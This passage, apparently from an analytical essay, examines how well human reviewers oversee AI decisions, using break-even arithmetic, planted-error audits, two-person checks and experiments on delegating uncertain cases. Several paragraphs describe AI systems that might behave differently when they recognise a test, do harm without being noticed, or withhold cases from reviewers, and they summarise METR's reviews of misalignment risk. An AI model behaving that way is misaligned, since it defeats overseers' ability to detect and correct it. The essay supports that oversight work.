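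"Reliably" is a high standard, and an unreliable reviewer who catches four errors in ten may still be worth having. Green's objection also applies only to people who judge individual decisions as the algorithm makes them. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight and distinguish it from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns over many cases and redesign or retrain the system. A hospital administrator who compares error rates between groups of patients every month doesn't need to spot the mistake in any one scan.

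Green wants the main safeguard to apply before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. It could not use the algorithm until the justification had passed public review. The agency would have to prove its case before anyone is harmed, but this relies on officials and the public being able to judge the evidence.

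Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. A named overseer is also someone in the organisation who answers for a decision and can reconsider it for the people affected.

The accountability argument for human oversight is weaker than it sounds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an AI agent that services loans and proposes freezing customers' accounts. A human reviews 300 proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each over eight hours without a break. The reviewer approves the freezes, but the organisation remains legally responsible. The book uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system's failure without having had the authority or information to prevent it.

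The right to contest a decision is a much better argument for human oversight. Someone who appeals tells the reviewer which case to look at and may supply information the AI lacked, such as a payslip. This makes the reviewer's task far easier than finding a few mistakes among a thousand decisions. But the argument supports giving people a reviewer they can reach, who has time to listen and the power to change the result. A clerk who approves every case in advance may offer none of these things.

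### When review helps and when it hurts

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of an AI's errors and wrongly reverses 5% of its correct answers. The table shows the results over 1,000 cases for a fairly good AI and a better one.

| | AI is 80% accurate | AI is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before review | 800 | 950 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 80 | 20 |
| Correct answers the reviewer spoils | 40 | 47.5 |
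| Correct after review | 840 | 922.5 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. The better AI simply makes fewer errors to correct and gives more right answers to spoil. Review breaks even when the two effects cancel out:

0.40 × error rate = 0.05 × (1 − error rate)

error rate = 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 11.1%

So this reviewer increases the number of correct answers if the AI is wrong more than 11.1% of the time, and reduces it if the AI is wrong less often. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment were further from helping. Given how often they corrected the 85%-accurate AI's mistakes and overruled its correct recommendations, the AI would have had to be wrong about 28% of the time for their review to fix as many errors as it introduced.

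Counting correct answers treats every mistake as equally bad. In cancer screening, letting an AI's wrong all-clear stand may lead to a death, whereas reversing a correct one means another scan. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful reversal, then with the 95% AI, the reviewer prevents 20 × 10 = 200 units of harm and causes 47.5, a net gain of 152.5. The break-even error rate falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 10 × 0.40), or about 1.2%, so review would reduce total harm until the AI was almost 99% accurate. This leaves out the reviewer's salary. A wrongful reversal can also do more harm than a missed error, for instance if a reviewer is prone to jailing defendants whom an algorithm correctly recommended for release.

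If all mistakes are about equally serious, these figures justify not having this reviewer check every answer from the 95% accurate AI, but they don't show that the AI should run without people. A reviewer who approved everything would provide no oversight, yet accuracy would be 95%, compared with 92.25% for the conscientious reviewer. Judging reviewers only by the number of correct decisions would therefore reward approving answers without checking them.

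The reviewer's two rates also depend on which cases they see. Suppose people appeal against 30 of the AI's 50 wrong decisions and 95 of its 950 right ones. The AI is wrong in 24% of those 125 cases, well above the break-even rate. If the same reviewer saw only the appeals, they would correct 12 decisions and spoil about 5, raising the number of right decisions from 950 to about 957. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would lower it to 922.5. Appeals would miss some mistakes, since few people contest a mistake in their favour and some don't know they can appeal.

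The rates also change as AI improves. People tend to check a more reliable system less. If the catch rate fell from 40% to 20% and wrongful reversals stayed at 5%, the break-even error rate would rise to 20%. The mistakes that a better AI still makes may also be harder to spot. An organisation that measured its reviewers with an old system therefore can't assume that they will do as well with a new one.

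### Failures that average accuracy hides

A test can show that an AI is usually right without showing much about its worst mistakes. If an AI gets through 1,000 cases without a catastrophic error, its true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, because an AI with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making none in the test (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, it would make about 3,000 catastrophic errors in a million cases.

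Even this calculation holds only if the test cases resemble the ones the AI will handle in use. Someone trying to fool the system will look for inputs on which it fails. A system that behaved differently when it recognised a test could have an excellent record and still be dangerous. A reviewer who catches 40% of ordinary errors also might not catch 40% of the errors that someone, or the AI, had made to look right.

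This matters most for AI that developers think might pursue aims nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which develops Claude, assessed whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined that assessment for METR, which evaluates AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

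Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the review contains no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

A safety argument that relies on limited capability can be sound for the models it covers. A bank needs little evidence that a trainee is honest if the trainee can't open the vault, but it needs better evidence if it gives the trainee the code. Likewise, if a new model were better at every task, the old safety argument would no longer work, even if the new model behaved as well as the old one.

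Anthropic's own argument partly has this structure. Its first claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Among other limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly as models grow. It also acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than it thinks, which would make good results in those evaluations less reassuring.

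Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year. They also say that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so a developer may not know when an argument that relies on a model's limited capability no longer holds.

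METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. METR had much better access than before, and it again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Most of the experiments on trust examine whether people rely on AI about as much as its accuracy warrants. That is the wrong comparison for misalignment, because the ability that makes an AI accurate also makes it better at doing harm unnoticed if it ever tries. A supervisor who sees an AI do excellent work may reasonably expect fewer unintended mistakes and check less often, which would make deliberate harm even less likely to be caught.

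### Helping reviewers catch more

Paying people for accuracy and giving them feedback on how they did made them reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers. Employers could do the same for reviewers. Employers can also change the order in which reviewers see information, which cases they get and what they know about the AI.

Organizations could require reviewers to record their own answer before they see the AI's. The quiz teams in Gor and colleagues' tournaments did this, and the AIs seldom misled them. But the players were experts, and no team saw the AI's answer first, so it is unclear how much the order helped.

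Reviewers who answer first will probably give the AI's advice too little weight, as people tend to do once they have committed to an answer. Suppose answering first raised the share of errors that a reviewer catches from 40% to 60%, but also raised wrongful reversals from 5% to 10%. With the 95% AI, the reviewer would correct 30 answers and spoil 95 in every 1,000, which is worse than before if all mistakes are equally harmful. If a missed error were ten times as harmful as a wrongful reversal, the net gain, measured in wrongful reversals, would rise from 152.5 to 205. The reviewer would also have to do the whole job on every case, so the AI would save little time.

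Employers can also plant errors by mixing in cases where they know the AI's output is wrong, checking whether reviewers notice, and correcting the output before it affects anyone. This may keep reviewers alert, since people in the flight-simulator experiments noticed more of the automated monitor's failures when its reliability varied. Planted errors would similarly make a good system seem less consistent, although the experiments varied the monitor's actual reliability.

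Planted errors also let the employer measure how well oversight is working. If a reviewer catches 12 of 30, the best estimate of the catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 58%. If the reviewer catches 120 of 300, the range narrows to about 34% to 46%. The employer would also need to include cases where the AI's answer is known to be correct, to measure how often the reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one.

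*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like control but have little practical effect. It recommends tracking the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, and whether they could change outcomes. Few organisations could defend a review process without figures like these. A low override rate is ambiguous by itself, because it may mean that the AI is good or that nobody is checking its output.

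Article 14 has its own safeguard for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each independently catches 40% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones, together they catch 64% of false matches (1 − 0.6²) but also block nearly 10% of true ones (1 − 0.95²). That loss is reasonable if a false match could get an innocent person arrested.

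In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because two people looking at the same blurry photograph and the same match score are likely to make the same mistake. Having a partner made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment, although those pairs worked together. The two-person rule also need not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

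Information about where the AI is strong may help people decide which cases to leave to it. In *On the Effect of Contextual Information on Human Delegation Behavior* (2024), 240 participants judged whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, and could delegate each case to an AI. One group saw how the AI performed on different kinds of people. Another saw facts about the data, such as how income varied with a characteristic. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither.

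Only people who saw both kinds of information did significantly better with the AI than the control group. This makes sense because knowing that an AI is weak on a certain type of case doesn't help someone who is even weaker on it. To delegate well, people need to compare the AI's chances of being right with their own in each case. Most capability demonstrations provide only a single overall accuracy figure, which doesn't tell people either of these.

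### Passing uncertain cases to people

People may do better if they don't have to choose which cases to delegate. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) had 449 online workers classify 100 photographs, for example by picking a dog's breed from a list of ten categories. The workers earned 5 cents for each correct answer. Some worked alone. Others learned how accurate an image-recognition AI was and could delegate any photograph to it without seeing its answer.

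For the rest, the researchers reversed the roles. They used the AI's answer when its confidence score was at least 0.717 (the average accuracy of people working alone) and the person's answer otherwise.

| Arrangement | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77% |
| AI passed uncertain photographs to people | 87.0% |

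Letting people delegate to the AI made no significant difference to their accuracy (p = 0.12). When the AI could hand photographs it was uncertain about to a person, accuracy was 10 points higher than with the AI alone, and only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI would have done by itself.

People could improve on the AI's results despite being less accurate overall because they were better at some of the photographs that were hard for it. For example, if the AI has high confidence on 70 of 100 photographs, and gets 92% of those and 42% of the other 30 right, its total is about 77. If people judge those 30 instead and get 75% right, the pair's total is about 87.

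In principle, people could have done even better by delegating the right photographs themselves. They delegated the ones they thought were hard, but they often misjudged which ones were. Among photographs that fewer than 70% of people classified correctly, difficulty had no significant effect on how often people delegated.

Two more experiments tried to improve people's poor delegation. Feedback didn't increase delegation or improve results. People given a rule to delegate whenever they were unsure delegated considerably more and performed as well as the AI, but no better. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, a later version of the work, concludes that algorithm aversion can't explain the poor delegation. People seemed to appreciate the AI's help but didn't know the limits of their own ability. They already knew how accurate the AI was, so showing them that it was better would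 have made little difference.

The 87% may be hard to match in a real workplace. The researchers combined the answers afterwards, so people classified all 100 photographs without knowing which ones the AI would hand to them and without seeing its guesses. A radiologist who gets only the hard scans, each with the AI's tentative reading, might defer to that reading. Hiding the AI's reading until the radiologist has answered would be closer to the experiment.

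This remedy is already on some compliance checklists. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for employers preparing for the AI Act, mentions "learning to defer", or training an AI to recognise the cases it should leave to people. It also mentions showing reviewers several possible outputs instead of a single prediction.

However, having the AI refer uncertain cases to people works only if it tends to be less confident when it is wrong. People would not see its confident mistakes, and an AI that was deliberately hiding something would not refer that case. Letting the AI choose which cases people review also cedes control to it. Fügener and colleagues acknowledge that this reversal of roles may be undesirable in some settings. Under Article 14, overseers would still need the power to override the system in any particular situation, including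 cases it had not referred to them.

Reviewers could also check a random sample of the AI's confident answers. If the AI handled 900 of 1,000 cases itself and got 9 of those wrong, a random sample of 90 would have about a 60% chance of including at least one mistake, which the reviewer would still have to notice.
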